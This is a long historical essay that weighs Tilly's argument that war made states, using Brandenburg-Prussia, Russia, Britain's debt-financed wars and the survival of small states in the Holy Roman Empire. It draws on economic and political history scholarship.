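Frederick William, the Elector (ruling prince) of Brandenburg from 1640, inherited lands that the Thirty Years' War had depopulated. In July 1653 the Brandenburg Estates, an assembly of nobles, clergy and towns, granted him about 530,000 thalers over six and a half years, and he confirmed many of their privileges. Nobles could export their own grain freely and buy salt for their households untaxed. Their courts kept the right to hear their peasants' cases first. A peasant who sued his lord and lost could go to prison, "in order that others may refrain from similar mischievous complaints." Serfdom remained wherever it was already customary, and a peasant who claimed to be free had to prove it.

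The Estates kept considerable authority after this agreement. More recent scholars reject the older view of it as the founding charter of Prussian absolutism, according to the introduction to *The Brandenburg Recess*, an English translation of the text from German History in Documents and Images. Historians had long held that the nobles gave up their political power for control of their serfs, while the prince got a standing army. But the Elector was confirming a serfdom that already existed, and he cited earlier agreements of 1540 and 1572. He also promised to make no alliances without the Estates' consent, though neither side took that promise seriously.

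The larger change came two years later, when war broke out between Sweden and Poland. The Elector collected far more than the Estates had granted, used soldiers to enforce payment, and went on taxing after the peace of 1660. The 1653 grant had helped pay for the small force that made it possible for him to collect the additional taxes.

### How a supply office came to govern Prussia

In 1655 the Elector set up a General War Commissariat to pay, feed and house his troops. Its officials soon supervised the taxes that funded this work. In the towns they ran an excise on consumer goods, and because busier towns paid more excise, they also began to regulate trades, oversee town councils and settle Protestant refugees from France. In 1723 Frederick William I, the Elector's grandson and by then King in Prussia, merged the commissariat with the office that managed the royal estates. The new body,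 the General Directory, ran most of the civil administration. It is a good example of Tilly's idea of the state as a by-product of war, because it grew out of an office set up less than seventy years earlier to supply soldiers.

The same king reorganized recruitment. Early in his reign, recruiting officers seized men, and so many young men fled that landlords complained of losing their labour. In 1733 he gave each regiment its own district, or canton, which for an infantry regiment contained about 5,000 households. The regiment enrolled the canton's boys and called up the men it needed. After initial training, it sent them home for most of the year to work on the farms. Captains kept the pay of men on leave and used some of it to hire foreigners. Nobles, many craftsmen and the heirs to farms were exempt.

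The Prussian army grew faster than the population or the revenue. In 1688 the Elector's successor inherited about 30,000 soldiers, 1.5 million subjects and a revenue of 3.4 million thalers. By 1740 Prussia had about 80,000 soldiers, 2.2 million subjects and a revenue of 7 million thalers. The number of soldiers per hundred inhabitants rose from 2 to 3.6, while revenue per soldier fell from about 113 thalers to 88. Unlike Russia, which took recruits from their villages for good, Prussia sent trained men home. This helped it sustain the larger army because landlords got their labourers back for the harvest.

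### What protection the peasants received

Russian peasants near the southern frontier needed an army. Crimean Tatars raided for slaves and carried off tens of thousands of people in the seventeenth century, and the tsars built long lines of forts against them. By Tilly's test this was legitimate protection, at least where the forts worked, because the threat was real and the tsars didn't control the raiders.

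The Prussian case looks much worse. Frederick II invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740, the year he became king, and Saxony in 1756. Austria, Russia and France then fought him together. In January 1758 Russian troops marched unopposed to Königsberg, in the east of his kingdom, and by the end of the war Prussia had lost perhaps a tenth of its people. His subjects had paid for the army he used to start these wars, and then for defence against the invasions that followed.

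Peasants also needed protection from their landlords, and the two countries differed in whether they could seek it from the ruler. The Elector punished groundless lawsuits in 1653, but he left peasants a right of appeal, and he and his successors refused to close their courts to villagers. Labour was so scarce after the Thirty Years' War that villagers could bargain, and they learned to play the nobles off against the ruler. The Elector had his own reason to hear their complaints, since a peasant ruined by his landlord paid no tax. In Russia, Catherine II forbade serfs in 1767 to petition her against their landlords.

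That left the landlord as the main source of whatever help a Russian serf could get. A decree of 1734 required him to feed his serfs in bad years, though enforcement was weak. The historian Dennison found highly coercive estates alongside others where the landlord's rules came close to a rule of law, so the protection a serf received depended heavily on who owned him. Bartlett adds in *Serfdom and State Power in Imperial Russia* that serfs in the strict sense, those belonging to noble landlords, were only part of the peasantry.

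One Russian tax comes very close to Tilly's definition of a racket. The army had few barracks before the nineteenth century, so soldiers lived in private homes, which distressed the householders. Towns that had no soldiers to house paid an extra tax. This can be seen more kindly as a way to spread a shared burden, since householders who took soldiers in received an allowance for feeding them, but the townspeople were still paying the state to keep its own troops away.

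### Causes of serfdom other than war

Rulers' need for armies may explain why they gave landlords serfs, but some historians and economists argue that landlords also had their own reasons for wanting serfdom. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that free land, free peasants and landowners who live off others' labour cannot all exist together. Where land is free, a peasant can farm for himself, so he will not work for a landowner for less than he could earn alone. The landowner can collect rent only if someone stops the peasant from leaving. Russia around 1600 and Brandenburg after 1648 both fit this argument well.

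But scarce labour also gives peasants bargaining power. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, serfdom declined in the west. Domar accepted that his argument could not predict the outcome without taking politics into account, because serfdom also required a government willing to restrict peasants' freedom. The Russian government was willing because it needed cavalry, so the labour and military explanations complement each other.

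Grain exports offer another explanation. From the sixteenth century, landlords near the Baltic sold rye to Amsterdam and other western cities, and they wanted unpaid labour to grow more of it. Brandenburg's nobles valued this trade enough to secure duty-free exports in 1653. The grain trade explains much less in Russia, which exported little grain when the law of 1649 bound the peasants to the land.

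Poland is the hardest case for the military explanation. Its nobles exported grain and imposed a severe serfdom, yet its kings were weak and its army was small. So serfdom did not require a ruler who was building up an army. In Russia, the nobles' service to the state had justified serfdom, but serfdom continued after that exchange broke down. Peter the Great had made service compulsory for nobles, but Pintner estimates that only about 19 percent of male nobles were serving around 1762. Even if half of all male nobles were too young or too old to serve, more than half of those eligible were not serving. Peter III released the nobles from compulsory service in 1762, but the serfs were not freed until 1861.

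War better explains why the tsars first helped landlords hold peasants than why serfdom lasted. By the eighteenth century the state depended on landlords to collect taxes and deliver recruits, so it could not easily free the serfs without replacing the landlords in those roles.

### Did scarcity make government bulkier?

Tilly's rule implies that Russia and Prussia should both have built large administrations, because their rulers wanted big armies and had little trade to tax. Pintner's figures for the 1750s show that supporting an army strained Prussia more than Russia.

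| State | Population (millions) | Army | Inhabitants per soldier | Soldiers as share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 21.6 | 292,000 | 74 | 1.4% |
| France | 22.0 | 330,000 | 67 | 1.5% |
| Austria | 18.3 | 201,000 | 91 | 1.1% |
| Prussia | 3.7 | 155,000 | 24 | 4.2% |

Many of Prussia's soldiers were foreigners, so the army took a smaller share of the king's own subjects than the last column implies, but Prussia still had to feed them all. It had 24 inhabitants per soldier, or about 12 males to support each one. Pintner calculated that Russia needed 26 in 1763, so Prussia could not have supported its army at Russian levels of taxation.

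Prussia fits the rule in its towns, where the excise brought in officials who regulated much of daily life. It fits less well in the countryside, where a district usually had one royal commissioner, himself a local noble, and the landlords ran the village courts.

Russia fits Tilly's rule less well than Prussia does. It had less trade, so under the rule it should have had an extensive tax administration. Yet most historians agree that even nineteenth-century Russia was "undergoverned", according to a study of the poll tax on the history site Brewminate. Peter the Great had designed the tax to be easy to calculate, and its base stayed fixed for decades. Poverty had led the state to leave much of the collecting to landlords and village communities. The rule still holds if landlords' stewards count as part of the tax administration, but by that definition almost any poor country would confirm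 it.

The timing also fits the war-making argument poorly, because civil government grew most, relative to the army, when war was a lighter burden on the budget. Pintner's budget figures, which are rough before 1781, show the army's share of state spending falling from 50 percent in 1725 to 26 percent in 1781, while the share spent on internal administration and tax collection rose from 31 to 54 percent. Pintner links part of this growth to Catherine II's attention to the provinces, which also raised revenue.

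Stuurman notes that Tilly, in his 1990 book, grouped Prussia with Britain, France and Spain rather than placing it on the coercion-intensive path. These were large states on the edge of Europe's belt of trading cities, where capital was "accessible but not overwhelming." The grouping makes sense for taxes, since the excise drew revenue from the towns and the king's grain and wool reached western markets. Stuurman also thinks Prussia counts against the claim that bargaining over war strengthened representative assemblies.

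The protection-racket model fits Prussia less well on credit, because Frederick William I saved money rather than borrowing it as other kings did. About half of his revenue came from his own estates. When he died in 1740, he left about 8 million thalers in coin, more than a year's revenue, packed in barrels in the cellars of his Berlin palace. His son, Frederick II, spent it fighting for Silesia and needed a British subsidy in the next war.

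## Britain, 1688 to 1815: war paid for with public credit

The British government that subsidized Frederick II borrowed much of what it spent on war and taxed the public to pay the interest. Tilly called this path capitalized coercion. Like a Prussian king, a British king ruled a large territory and kept his own army and navy, but he could not tax or borrow without Parliament, where landowners and many of his creditors sat. Historians call the result a fiscal-military state, one organized mainly to tax and borrow for war.

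Before 1688, lenders had good reason to avoid the English Crown. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) describe a one-year loan of nearly £100,000 that James I took from London in 1617 at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, and he made the lenders renew the loan every year. The Crown then paid no interest for several years and repaid the lenders only in 1628. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

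William of Orange, who commanded the Dutch Republic's forces, landed with an army in 1688 and took the throne from James II. This change of king, known as the Glorious Revolution, brought England into William's war with Louis XIV of France. Government spending rose from £1.8 million in 1688 to £7.9 million in 1697, and taxes alone could not cover it.

### The loan that founded the Bank of England

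In 1694 Parliament voted new duties on shipping and on beer and other drinks as security for a loan of £1.2 million at 8 percent. The lenders received £96,000 a year in interest and another £4,000 for managing the loan. Because the law set the duties aside for the loan, William could not spend them on his regiments and make the lenders wait.

The lenders formed a company, the Bank of England. Investors subscribed a third of the loan on the first day, another third over the next two, and the rest within ten days, though the organizers had feared that money would come in slowly. Parliament forbade the Bank to lend the Crown more without parliamentary consent.

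The government could then spend the £1.2 million on the war at once, while the tax that supported it came in gradually. Excise officers measured the beer at breweries and charged brewers by the barrel, and the brewers passed the duty on to drinkers through higher prices. The Exchequer, the royal treasury, passed £100,000 a year to the Bank, which paid its shareholders. Several taxes that Parliament had reserved for early loans brought in too little, so in 1698 it created a separate fund to cover the shortfalls, and lenders no longer had to estimate how much each tax would raise.

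If William had stopped paying interest to the Bank of England, it would soon have been unable to pay its own creditors, and he would have ruined the company he needed for his next loan.

In 1709 the Bank lent another £400,000 and asked for no extra interest, in return for a longer charter. The same £96,000 a year now paid the interest on £1.6 million, which brought the rate down from 8 percent to 6. Two other chartered companies, the New East India Company and the South Sea Company, made similar bargains. Until the late 1740s the three together held more than 90 percent of the government's long-term debt, according to Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*

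### What each war added

The debt grew in every major war. The figures up to 1750 come from North and Weingast, and the later ones are rounded official totals.

| War | Debt before (£ million) | Debt after (£ million) | Debt after ÷ debt before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Years' War, 1688–97 | 1 | 16.7 | 17 |
| Spanish Succession, 1701–14 | 14.2 | 36.2 | 2.5 |
| Austrian Succession, 1740–48 | 47.4 | 78 | 1.6 |
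| Seven Years' War, 1756–63 | about 75 | about 133 | 1.8 |
| American Independence, 1775–83 | about 127 | about 240 | 1.9 |
| Wars with France, 1793–1815 | about 240 | about 745 | 3.1 |

In 1697 the public debt equalled about 40 percent of a year's national income. O'Brien (2008), in *The History, Nature and Economic Significance of an Exceptional Fiscal State*, estimates that it was about equal to a year's income by 1720 and 2.7 times a year's income after Waterloo. Creditors received 24 percent of taxes in the peace of 1698 to 1702 and about 60 percent after 1815. War took between half and three quarters of public revenue during the eighteenth century, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of *The Sinews of Power*, the historian John Brewer's 1989 book on the British state.

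The interest rate the government paid on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 6.25 percent in 1707, 5 percent in 1721 and 3 percent in 1731.

Taxes took only 3 to 4 percent of national income in the 1680s. Tilly wrote that they rose from 15 to 24 percent during the Napoleonic Wars, almost three times the French level. Later work is roughly consistent with his figures. *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2013) puts British taxes at more than 10 percent of output by the end of the eighteenth century. In O'Brien's figures, tax receipts multiplied by about fifteen between the 1680s and the years just after Waterloo, while output roughly tripled. This implies that the tax share grew about fivefold, to between 15 and 20 percent. Parliament had abolished the income tax by then, so a wartime peak of 24 percent is plausible, but neither source gives the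 wartime share year by year.

Wars also left British spending higher than before, the "ratchet effect" that Tilly noted in taxes across Europe. Spending fell from £7.9 million in 1697 to £3.2 million in 1700, still nearly twice the level of 1688. It reached £9.8 million in 1710 and was down to £5.6 million in 1730. Interest explains much of the lasting increase. At 4 percent, the debt of 1730 cost about £2.1 million a year, more than the entire government had spent in 1688. Deficits, by contrast, rose in each major war from 1688 to 1815 and fell when it ended, and the government ran small surpluses in peacetime, according to *Political Transformations and Public Finances* (2012).

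Wartime increases in the overall level of taxation lasted better than particular taxes did. The income tax, which began in 1799, brought in about £156 million during the wars with France, more than any other war tax. Parliament abolished it in 1816, less than a year after Waterloo. The government still had to pay interest on its war debt, and most of that money now came from taxes on things people bought.

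### How a lower interest rate buys a larger army

Suppose two governments can each raise £1 million a year in new taxes to pay the interest on a war loan, and neither ever has to repay the principal. If one pays 4 percent interest and the other 8 percent, the first can borrow £25 million and the second £12.5 million. If a soldier costs £25 a year, or £125 over a five-year war, the first government can keep 200,000 men in the field and the second 100,000 with the same annual tax revenue.

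The first country can be much smaller than its rival. If it has 8 million people and its rival has 24 million, the new tax costs 30 old pence per person in the first country and 10 in the second. The first country does not need to raise all its soldiers at home either, since it can hire them abroad, as the Dutch did, or pay an ally such as Frederick II to fight.

The large country could match the small one's army by doubling its new tax to 20 pence a head, which would still be a lighter burden. So cheap credit gives a small country the advantage only while its larger rival cannot or will not raise taxes further. The small country must also keep paying its creditors £1 million a year after the peace, and it needs another new tax for the next war unless interest rates fall. If it replaces its 4 percent loans with 3 percent ones, it saves £250,000 a year, enough to pay the interest on another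 £8.3 million.

### Why lenders trusted Parliament

A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay. North and Weingast argued that this reason is weakest in a war, when he needs money most. Suppose a default would save a king £1 million now, and future loans are worth £150,000 a year to him. If he discounts the future at 10 percent a year, those loans are worth £150,000 ÷ 0.10 = £1.5 million today, so he repays. If he fears losing his throne and discounts at 20 percent, they are worth £750,000, so he defaults.

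Lenders needed more assurance than the king's reputation. After 1688 he could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lose. He could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him, and he had too little income of his own to govern alone. Parliament's supporters had also removed two kings in forty years. In exchange for these limits, Parliament voted William enough tax to fight France. North and Weingast thought this bargain made the Crown's promises credible, citing the growth of the debt from £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years.

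North and Weingast also asked why Parliament did not start cheating creditors as the Crown had. Part of their answer was that any group seeking favours now had to win over both the Crown and Parliament, and then face independent courts.

Interest rates fit this argument poorly. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well, and its debt per head stayed below the Dutch level until around 1780. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that some of the eventual fall came from cheaper capital in both countries. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward constitutional reform in the short run.

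Cox replied that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. Charging a higher rate to a king who might default makes default more tempting to him, so cautious lenders mostly lend less, or for shorter periods. Before 1693 the Crown got no voluntary long-term loans, so there is no earlier long-term rate to compare. Once such loans existed, their cost fell from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699. Cox's reply works well for the 1690s, but it does less to explain why Britain took another thirty years to match the best rates on the Continent.

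Party politics may fill part of that gap. A parliament's power to block a default protects creditors only if most of its members want to pay, and a landowner who paid land tax and held no government debt might have preferred not to. In an early paper, Stasavage argued that creditors were safe because they belonged to the Whigs, a coalition that also agreed on religion and foreign policy and could make its members vote together. His later study, *Partisan politics and public debt* (2007), found statistical evidence that credibility depended more directly on which party was in power than on the constitution. In his account, the change in public finance became secure only in 1715, when the Whigs began a long period of one-party rule. The rates fit this timing, but peace with France in 1713 could also have brought them down.

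Cox thinks North and Weingast chose the wrong mechanism. If a tax reserved for a loan brings in too little, either the king or Parliament can cause a default by refusing to agree to a new tax, so neither can prevent a default alone. Parliament instead gained control over whether the Crown could borrow, and a way to punish misuse of the money.

Parliament got much of this control by granting taxes for short periods. It gave James II most of his revenue for life, but it gave William the customs for six months, then another six, then a year. Cox measured the difference by calculating how much of a monarch's income Parliament could threaten to end. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which roughly £0.69 million was permanent. The other £2.21 million could stop within a year. Discounted for that year at 10 percent, it was worth £2.01 million (£2.21 million ÷ 1.1), or 69 percent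 of their income, compared with 7 percent for James.

Threatening to stop the money was still clumsy, because doing so with troops in the field might lose the war. Over the next two decades, Parliament found that it could force out the minister responsible instead. Ministers had to answer for the king's acts, and the king needed ministers whom Parliament would support. Cox considers this the greatest achievement of the period, because Parliament could now punish bad spending without cutting off the army's funds.

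His evidence on loans also helps to separate the effect of the constitution from that of the war. Loans that Parliament authorized averaged about 5 percent of royal income a year under Charles II and James II, and about 75 percent in the first years of William and Mary. War cannot fully explain the rise, because the share had stayed low during Charles's war with the Dutch and was still 46 percent in 1699 and 1700, after the peace with France. This is strong evidence that Parliament took over royal borrowing. That the change made lenders more confident is a reasonable inference.

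O'Brien (2001), in *Fiscal Exceptionalism*, objects to starting the story in 1688. Parliament introduced the excise during the Civil War of the 1640s, which had begun partly as a tax revolt. Charles II's ministers took customs collection back from private contractors around 1670 and excise collection about twelve years later, so William inherited a working tax service. Cox accepts most of this but answers that an efficient tax office could have served an absolute king just as well. The two accounts are compatible, since lenders needed both officials who could collect the tax and a political bargain that kept the king from spending it elsewhere.

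### The French comparison

France had about three times Britain's population, and its king could impose many taxes without a national parliament. Yet Britain's debt in 1714 equalled only about six years of government spending, while Louis XIV died owing eighteen years' revenue.

The French crown suspended or cut payments to its creditors in 1648, 1661, 1715, 1770 and 1788. After the defaults of 1661 and 1715 it also set up special courts that tried financiers for excessive profits and fined them heavily. These measures resembled the forced bargains of the early Stuarts, on a much larger scale.

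Comparing the interest rates that governments offered makes a government that defaults look more creditworthy than it was. In the early 1690s the French crown offered lenders 5 percent, while the English Crown paid about 10 percent even on short loans. The economic historian Stephan Epstein used these rates, which Cox reports, to argue that England was only catching up with the Continent. But a lender who bought a 5 percent French annuity and later saw the crown halve the payments earned much less than 5 percent.

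France also raised substantial taxes. By the late eighteenth century, the British and French governments both collected the equivalent of 10 to 20 days of an unskilled worker's wages per inhabitant a year, according to Karaman and Pamuk. England had started from a much lower level. Its central revenue, measured in silver, had grown more than sixtyfold since the early sixteenth century, while France's had grown more than fifteenfold.

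O'Brien thinks Britain's advantage owed a good deal to this low starting point, as well as to Parliament. Around the middle of the seventeenth century, Louis XIII had five times the revenue of Charles I, and France and Spain had already raised taxes much of the way to what their subjects would bear. English kings had failed for so long to tax their subjects heavily that their successors had room to raise taxes.

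Stasavage suggests in a book on the two countries that a French parliament on the English model would probably not have protected creditors, given the balance of parties in France. In August 1788 Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, which had not met since 1614, and a few days later he suspended some payments. He was seeking the kind of consent that William had obtained in the 1690s, but by then he had little credit left to bargain with.

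### Who paid

From 1713 about three quarters of British tax revenue came from indirect taxes, mainly customs and excise. Households paid them when they bought beer, salt, soap, candles or tea, whether or not anyone in the household could vote. Landowners also paid a land tax, but they controlled its assessment. Each county and town owed a fixed quota that hardly changed between 1694 and 1798, and O'Brien writes that propertied Englishmen insisted on keeping the state ignorant of their real incomes.

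As in Holland, interest moved part of the tax revenue from people who bought taxed goods to people with savings. At times, creditors received 60 percent of taxes. But they lent to the state at only 3 or 4 percent, which was hardly excessive, so little of the interest was tribute.

Merchants gained more from the navy than from government borrowing. In 1698 the economic writer Charles Davenant complained that the high interest rates the government paid were restricting trade, because merchants had to compete with the Treasury for loans.

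It also matters which goods were taxed. Brewer described the excise as a tax on goods made at home. He considered its officers, who travelled the country measuring vats and inspecting shops, the most efficient administrators in the government. His account counts against Tilly's claim that England taxed a rich economy with a fairly small apparatus. *Dissecting the Sinews of Power* (Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues, 2025) used the tax offices' records to separate the revenue by product. It found that excise officers had taxed imports such as tea and tobacco since the seventeenth century, often in the port of London. Traded goods supplied about 40 percent of indirect taxes early in the eighteenth century and more than half around 1800, whereas the older series had shown their share falling to about 30 percent.

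The new figures restore some support for Tilly's claim, because trade was cheaper to tax. Britain still differed from Denmark, since nearly half the money came from taxes on goods made at home. Dal Bó and colleagues counted doubtful cases such as salt as domestic, so their estimate for trade is probably too low.

### Naval protection and the slave trade

Tea, tobacco, coffee, spices and sugar supplied over half of the revenue from traded goods in 1818. British force had helped to secure much of this trade, against European rivals and the people who lived where the goods came from. The share of England's wars that involved fighting outside Europe rose from 39 percent between 1600 and 1700 to 65 percent between 1700 and 1850. Duties on the trade helped to pay for the navy that protected it. A warship with 74 guns cost £50,000 to build in 1780, ten times as much as the largest factory in England,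 but if the government borrowed that sum at 5 percent, £2,500 a year in sugar or tobacco duty could pay the interest.

By Tilly's test, some of this protection was legitimate, because French privateers did attack British shipping and Louis XIV backed James II's attempts to return. But William had brought England into his war, and the danger of invasion came largely from the Revolution that had put him on the throne. In later colonial wars, Britain often attacked first and then charged its subjects for defence against retaliation.

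Slave traders were among the merchants whom the navy protected. British ships carried more than 3 million enslaved Africans towards the Americas, and from 1730 Parliament paid £10,000 a year to maintain the trading forts on the West African coast. This public money gave slave traders a protection rent, because they would otherwise have had to pay for the forts themselves.

The South Sea Company was the most direct link between public credit and the slave trade. The government founded it in 1711 to take over war debt, and the holders of that debt became its shareholders. In the peace of 1713, Britain obtained from Spain the right to sell 4,800 enslaved people a year in Spanish America, and the government gave this right to the company. People who had lent money for the war could now hope to profit from the slave-trading rights Britain had won in it.

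British forces were part of the danger that enslaved people faced. In 1760, soldiers and sailors helped Jamaica's planters crush a revolt by people who grew the sugar that Britain taxed.

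## The Holy Roman Empire: did war make states larger?

Britain, Prussia and Russia survived the wars of early modern Europe, so studying them reveals little about states that were bad at fighting. Tilly thought war destroyed most of those states, leaving Europe with fewer, larger states. The Holy Roman Empire is the hardest case for this claim, because hundreds of small states survived there through centuries of war.

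The Empire covered most of Central Europe until 1806. Its elected emperor directly governed only his own family's lands. Elsewhere, princes, counts, bishops, abbots and city councils collected the taxes and judged most disputes. The Empire's members ranged from large territories such as Brandenburg to abbeys with a few villages.

### How small states stayed alive

In 1495 the Diet, an assembly of the Empire's princes and cities, banned private war between members and set up a court to settle their disputes. But the Empire had no standing army and relied on princes to enforce its judgments. In 1607 Duke Maximilian of Bavaria occupied the free city of Donauwörth to carry out a sentence against it, then kept the city as security for his costs.

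Small states also formed alliances. According to the political scientist Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), a league of Swabian cities raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry in 1385, an army to rival any major power's. Three years later the league lost a battle at Döffingen to a smaller force, partly because some forty city representatives had to agree on each manoeuvre. Emperors also often protected the minor counts, abbots and cities because they needed allies against the great princes.

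The Church also helped keep the Empire's territories separate. Bishops and abbots governed many of them and had no legitimate children, so a neighbour could not acquire a bishopric by marrying into a ruling family. When a bishop died, the cathedral clergy elected another.

A small state was in greater danger from the extinction of its ruling family than from conquest. Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand (2024), in *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity*, traced who ruled each of 2,382 German towns in every year from 1400 to 1789 and identified 636 territories. In an average year, 0.21 percent of territories vanished because the ruling family died out, 0.13 percent because of conflict and 0.06 percent because their rulers sold them. Over a century, these rates imply a risk of about 19 percent from extinction, 12 percent from conflict and 6 percent from sale. Towns, too, mostly changed hands without fighting.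 About 0.65 percent got a new ruler in an average year, but only 0.07 percent through violence.

### How most of them disappeared

French armies conquered the Empire's lands west of the Rhine in the 1790s, and a peace treaty of 1801 promised compensation to princes who had lost territory there. In 1803 the Diet compensated them by abolishing nearly all the church states and 45 of the 51 free cities. Three years later, sixteen princes left the Empire to join a confederation under Napoleon, and they absorbed many of their smaller neighbours. Emperor Francis II then dissolved the Empire. The German Confederation that replaced it in 1815 had about forty members.

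War did destroy most of the small German states, but late and indirectly. Typically, a foreign army broke the legal order that protected both abbots and princes, and an abbot then lost his lands to a German prince who had never attacked him. The princes who gained most had made terms with the foreign power whose army had broken that order.

### Abramson: the typical state stayed small

Abramson mapped the states of Europe from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if it could raise taxes, was not occupied by a foreign power, and did not share a ruler with another territory. By this rule, the trading city of Lübeck became a state in 1226, when it gained the right to collect taxes and tolls. Nassau became two states in 1255, when a count's two sons divided his lands.

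The typical state shrank between 1100 and 1790. To reduce the influence of very large states, Abramson averaged the logarithms of the sizes and converted the result back. This measure fell from 8,372 square kilometres in 1100 to about 550 in 1790, and the median fell from 15,106 to about 290. The ordinary average grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, which appears to support Tilly, but a few very large states such as Russia pull it up. For most of the period, more than three quarters of states were smaller than this average.

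Small states also lasted longer. Abramson compared two states that had each existed for a century, one larger than three quarters of the others and one larger than only a quarter. The larger one was about a third less likely to survive the next period. He found no sign that this pattern changed between 1450 and 1700, when cannon, new fortifications and bigger armies should have favoured large states.

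He attributed this to commercial wealth. Before mass conscription, a rich city could hire soldiers and buy guns just as a king could, so it could resist princes who wanted to absorb it. To test this, he divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and compared each square's urban population with the number of states in it.

Small states may also have helped towns to grow, so a simple comparison could mislead. Abramson therefore used changes in climate that moved a square's temperature closer to or further from the best for growing wheat. Better harvests could feed larger towns, and he assumed that temperature affected borders only through towns. On this assumption, doubling a square's urban population added between 0.4 and 0.9 of a state. The assumption is debatable, since a good harvest might also help a prince feed an army. Abramson calculated that the finding would hold even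 if temperature also had a direct effect on borders about a third as large as the effect he attributed to towns.

Counting the Empire's members as separate states is the critical choice, because treating the Empire as one loose state would give a very different trend. There is good reason to count them separately, since they sent envoys, formed alliances and fought wars. Abramson's regional figures are also partly compatible with Tilly's argument. In the belt of trading cities from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, states kept increasing in number and shrinking in size. Outside it, their number began to fall in the early fifteenth century and their average size began to rise in the early sixteenth.

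### Cederman and colleagues: war enlarged the large

In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) combined Abramson's border data with a list of 346 wars between states. They overlaid maps from successive five-year periods to measure how much land each state had taken from every other. They counted a gain as war-related only if the two states had fought on opposite sides during that period or just before it.

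Squaring each state's share of the total area and adding the squares measures how concentrated territory was. The result is the chance that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490, equivalent to a Europe divided into eleven equal states, to 0.23 in 1790, roughly equivalent to four or five.

Part of the steep rise in the early sixteenth century may come from marriage. The emperor Charles V inherited Spain and Austria, and Abramson's rule on shared rulers counts such inheritances as a single state. Among the great powers, war accounted for most of Prussia's growth from the mid-seventeenth century and most of Russia's from the mid-sixteenth, but between 1490 and the Revolution, France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting.

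The strongest evidence comes from more than three million observations of pairs of states. Larger states gained more land from smaller ones than smaller ones gained from them, and the difference was much greater in war. For a state of 100,000 square kilometres and one of 1,000, the published estimates imply that war between them adds about 1.3 to the logarithm of the large state's gains from the small one, but only 0.6 to the logarithm of the small state's gains from the large one. States that had already won land in war also tended to win more in their next war, even when Cederman and colleagues compared each pair only with itself at other times.

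The evidence for that last pattern is weaker for countries as a whole. When Cederman and colleagues compared each country only with itself, the effect of past conquests on new gains became too small to distinguish from zero. Regressions of this kind also cannot rule out that some third advantage, such as capable officials, made states both larger and more warlike. However, the researchers checked peace treaties and found that they recorded a large majority of the war-related gains, which makes it unlikely that states usually expanded first and fought afterwards.

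### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies use the same borders, so their conclusions differ because of how they analyse them. A hypothetical continent of 40,000 square kilometres shows how much the conclusion depends on how size is measured.

| | Four equal states | One large, three small | The small ones merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes (square km) | 10,000 each | 37,000 and three of 1,000 | 37,000 and 3,000 |
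| Average size | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Typical size, from logarithms | 10,000 | about 2,470 | about 10,540 |
| Concentration | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the second column, one state has conquered most of the continent, yet the typical state has shrunk by three quarters. This counts against Tilly by Abramson's measure but for him by Cederman's. In the third column, the small states merge, which doubles the average size and quadruples the typical size but hardly affects concentration. Abramson's measure is therefore better for studying what happened to the Empire's small states, and Cederman's for studying who controlled most of Europe.

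The studies also cover different periods. The decline in typical state size that Abramson finds starts in 1100, and the number of states in Europe grew until the early thirteenth century. Cederman and colleagues start in about 1490, when Tilly thought the new phase of military expansion began. Much of the medieval break-up therefore cannot show whether later wars put states back together. This does not undermine Abramson's finding on survival, which also held in the later centuries.

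The two studies also treat conquest differently. Abramson counted a state as dead whether another state conquered it or absorbed it peacefully, and he did not match these deaths to wars. *War Did Make States* estimates a state's risk of disappearing separately for peacetime and wartime. Doubling a state's size raised this risk by about 27 percent in peacetime, since large states could also vanish through dynastic unions, but lowered it by about 8 percent in wartime. War multiplied the risk roughly twelvefold for a state of 300 square kilometres, about the median size in 1790, but did not raise it for states above about 70,000 square kilometres.

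This largely reconciles the two results. Small states did better on average but were in great danger whenever they were at war. The twelvefold figure probably overstates how dangerous war in general was to them, because a tiny state is most likely to appear in a list of wars when someone has attacked it directly.

The rule for war-related gains errs in the other direction, because Cederman and colleagues counted a transfer as peaceful when a weak state gave up land under threat. The rule would class most of the territory Bavaria took from its neighbours in 1803 as peaceful gains, because Bavaria had not been at war with them. A protection racket works mainly through threats, so the rule seriously undercounts the gains that matter to Tilly's argument.

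### Trade and the advantages of a single ruler

In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt gave a different explanation for why territorial states prevailed. He argued that the revival of trade produced three rival institutions: the territorial state, the city-state and the league of cities. A king could standardize weights and coinage across his realm and commit all his subjects to a treaty. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading cities in northern Europe, had no one with that power. Foreign governments preferred to deal with rulers who could keep their promises, and other rulers copied the institutions that worked, so a state could lose this competition without being defeated in war.

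Bellicists reply that these weaknesses mattered in war too. When the Hanseatic League fought Denmark in the 1360s, it could not compel all its members to take part, and the worst it could do to a city that refused to pay was expel it. Spruyt also objected that Tilly's theory was too Darwinian, because weak states often survived by bargaining and finding allies. Cederman and colleagues accept this and treat alliances as limiting conquest. This concession helps explain the Empire, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a small state's conquest and its survival are now both consistent with it.

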